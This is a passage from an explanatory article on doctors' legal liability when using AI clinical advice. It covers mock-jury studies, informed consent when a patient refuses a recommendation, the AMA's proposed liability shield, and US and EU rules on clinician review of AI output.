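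In a second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the team tested whether reading the scan twice protects the radiologist from blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people each read one of two versions of a case in which the AI flagged the scan but the radiologist still saw no bleed. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the undetected bleed worse. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after the flag.

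The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, so double reading may remove most of the penalty, although the two studies had different participants. The patient in the story suffered the same injury either way. The trials described earlier found no clear gain in accuracy from judging before seeing the AI's answer. A hospital could adopt double reading and lower its legal risk, but use more of its radiologists' time without making patients safer.

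A radiologist can also protect herself by ordering another test whenever the AI disagrees with her. In the invented example, she would send 49 people without a bleed for follow-up. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that testing to reduce legal risk causes patients anxiety and discomfort and raises costs for everyone. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals add to the pressure by storing the AI's findings permanently with the images, so a lawyer can find a dismissed flag years later.

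### Mock juries and treatment decisions

The evidence about treatment is more limited, and the two main studies use versions of the same hypothetical case. A doctor consults the hospital's AI about the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. In the original version by Tobia and colleagues, the standard dose is 900 mg every three weeks and the unusual one is 4,500 mg. The AI recommends one of the two, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rate from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

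Tobia and colleagues ran the experiment with US adults in 2020. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated it in 2023 and added German adults and German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts. The average ratings were:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
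| Standard | Unusual | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

Grouping the results by the dose the doctor gave separates the effect of the AI's recommendation from the effect of departing from standard care. In 2020, US participants rated the doctor about 1.2 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whichever dose that was. Giving the standard dose raised her rating by only about 0.7 points. The pattern held in 2023, as Tacconelli and colleagues conclude, but the AI's support then raised ratings by only about 0.4 points, a third as much as before.

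Participants judged accepting and rejecting unusual AI advice about equally, which gives little support to some legal scholars' fear that juries would punish doctors for following it. Anderson's warning may still be right, since the participants heard no expert witnesses and gave ratings rather than verdicts. In all four groups, participants gave the lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice and provided different care.

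Tobia and colleagues add that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. Suppose following a bad plan would injure 10 in 100 patients, and juries would blame the doctor for 40% of those injuries. Overriding it would injure 2 in 100, and juries would blame her for 70% of those. For every 100 patients, she would lose four cases by following the plan and an average of 1.4 by overriding it. So when a doctor has good grounds to think the AI is wrong about a dose, her legal interests and her patient's interests often don't conflict.

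### When the patient is the reason for the override

None of these experiments included a patient who had asked for something different. The neighbour's doctor would be rejecting standard advice, the choice participants rated lowest, but nobody has tested how jurors judge that choice when the patient asked for it.

That reason ought to matter. A radiologist who dismisses a flag disagrees with the AI about a fact, and the patient's injury shows that the AI was right. The neighbour's doctor may accept the AI's estimate of a 4% risk of stroke. A stroke wouldn't show that the decision was wrong, because the neighbour knew about the risk and preferred it to taking another daily drug. But if the record shows only that the AI recommended the drug and the doctor didn't prescribe it, a juror may conclude that this doctor, like the radiologist, ignored the AI.

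The law of informed consent is the doctor's main protection. Before treating a patient who can decide for herself, a doctor must tell her about the important risks, the benefits and the alternatives, including no treatment, and then get her agreement. Some US states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, a standard associated with the 1972 case *Canterbury v. Spence*.

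Consent also limits how far a doctor can shelter behind good advice. Suppose a doctor accepts the AI's plan, prescribes the correct 2.5 mg and never mentions bleeding. If the woman has a serious bleed, she can sue on the ground that she would have refused the drug had she known, and the correct dose is no answer to that claim. (In many states she would also have to show that a reasonable person would have refused.)

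A refusal has to be informed too. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a woman who had repeatedly declined a smear test died of cervical cancer. Her doctor had not explained the risks of going without it. The California Supreme Court held that a doctor's duty to inform patients extends to the risks of declining a recommended test. A note that records only "patient declined" therefore doesn't show whether the doctor explained those risks, which may be what matters most to a court.

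MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* lists questions that might come up in a claim, such as whether the clinician considered the AI's input, whether she overrode it and why, and whether she recorded her own reasoning. With the illustrative figures used earlier, the neighbour's doctor might write:

> The AI recommended apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day. I explained that of 1,000 women like her, about 40 would have a stroke this year without it and 14 with it, and that it would cause about 15 serious bleeds. She repeated this back correctly. She would rather accept the risk of a stroke than take another daily drug. We will discuss it again in three months.

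The note takes a minute or two to write. It shows that the doctor saw the recommendation, that the patient understood what she was refusing, and that she refused for her own reasons. It would also help a son who wasn't at the appointment and can't ask his mother why she refused.

Notes like this lose much of their value if doctors paste the same sentence into every chart. Hospitals can also unintentionally bias the choice. If the software requires a written reason for each override but none for an acceptance, a tired doctor will find it easier to accept. Requiring one line about the patient's wishes in both cases would remove that difference and catch doctors who prescribed the drug without asking what the patient wanted.

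### Should the law shield doctors?

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. When doctors have to use a particular tool, the AMA would make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harmful errors.

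The AMA's case is most convincing for errors a doctor can't see. An AI might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and she may have no way to check what data it used. Vendors can also write contracts that leave her responsible. In an Alabama case about a death after screening for heart abnormalities, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that an AMA framework from October targets indemnification clauses, which set out who pays if somebody sues.

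The proposal is hard to reconcile with the AMA's other positions, however. In June the AMA adopted policies that call physician oversight essential whenever AI is used in patient care, and Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the AMA insists AI can't replace doctors. If a doctor's review is essential, patients can fairly expect her to be held accountable for doing it badly. The shield's reach would depend largely on the words "as intended". If a tool's instructions tell the doctor to check every dose, a doctor who signs without looking isn't using it as intended, and the shield shouldn't cover her, so a court would have to determine who had actually checked.

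A liability shield could also leave some injured patients unable to sue anyone successfully. Showing that a doctor ignored a drug label is usually easier than proving what went wrong inside an opaque model. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that US courts are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do, which weakens this objection. Doctors themselves disagree about who should be liable. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI's bad outcome, and another 41% wanted the radiologist and the manufacturer to share it.

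The most serious problem with legal protection for following AI advice could be its effect on overrides. If the law protects a doctor who follows wrong advice but not one who rejects right advice, following the advice is always the safest choice for the doctor. The lawyer Sean Domnick, in *Can independent medical judgment survive AI in medicine?* (2026), argues that the loss of independent judgment is the real risk of AI in medicine. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by giving the same protection to a doctor who departs from the advice for a sensible reason recorded at the time, including a patient's informed refusal.

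### What regulators ask of the reviewer

US device law doesn't tell doctors how to review AI advice, but it uses their ability to do so as a test of which software needs regulating. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for clinicians falls outside the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
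3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban and displays the woman's age, her weight and the relevant line of the label could meet the fourth condition, but one that combines several hundred variables and shows only the result probably couldn't. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also treats sepsis alerts as devices, partly because a clinician in an emergency has little time for review.

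The fourth condition concerns what the software makes possible, so a product can meet it even if no doctor ever opens the explanation. The experiments with planted errors found that clinicians often accept wrong advice they could have checked. The condition also doesn't mention values. The weight a program gives to a stroke compared with a bleed is arguably part of the basis for its recommendation, but a developer can easily read the condition as covering only the medical evidence.

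The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026 to say it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. For an anticoagulant, whether only one option is appropriate can depend on the patient's wishes as well as her risk of stroke.

The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because hospitals find it hard to spot faults in a model they can't inspect. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods and avoid imposing monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk.

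A separate federal rule against discrimination requires physicians themselves to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA's summary of the final version. What counts as reasonable will probably depend on what the developer discloses, since a doctor could hardly have discovered alone that a hospital algorithm used spending as a measure of need.

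Some states reserve certain insurance decisions for humans. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified professional, not an AI tool, to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona followed with HB 2175, and *Can AI Replace Doctors?* (Cristante, 2026) reports that an algorithm will not have the final say under that law. These laws guard against wrongful refusals, so they don't protect a patient whose insurer approves a treatment she doesn't want. Their future is also uncertain because a federal executive order seeks to override state AI laws. *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence* (Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2026) notes that Congress had twice removed similar provisions from bills before passing them.

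The European Union's AI Act describes the reviewer's job in more detail. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and correctly interpret, disregard, override or reverse its output. Many AI medical devices count as high-risk. These duties were due to apply to them from August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone that to August 2028. For stand-alone systems that triage emergency patients, the new date is December 2027.

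Article 14 mainly places duties on the developer. Article 26 also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Giving doctors a "reject" button would do little to meet that requirement if the hospital allowed them only thirty seconds per plan, or called them in to explain every override.
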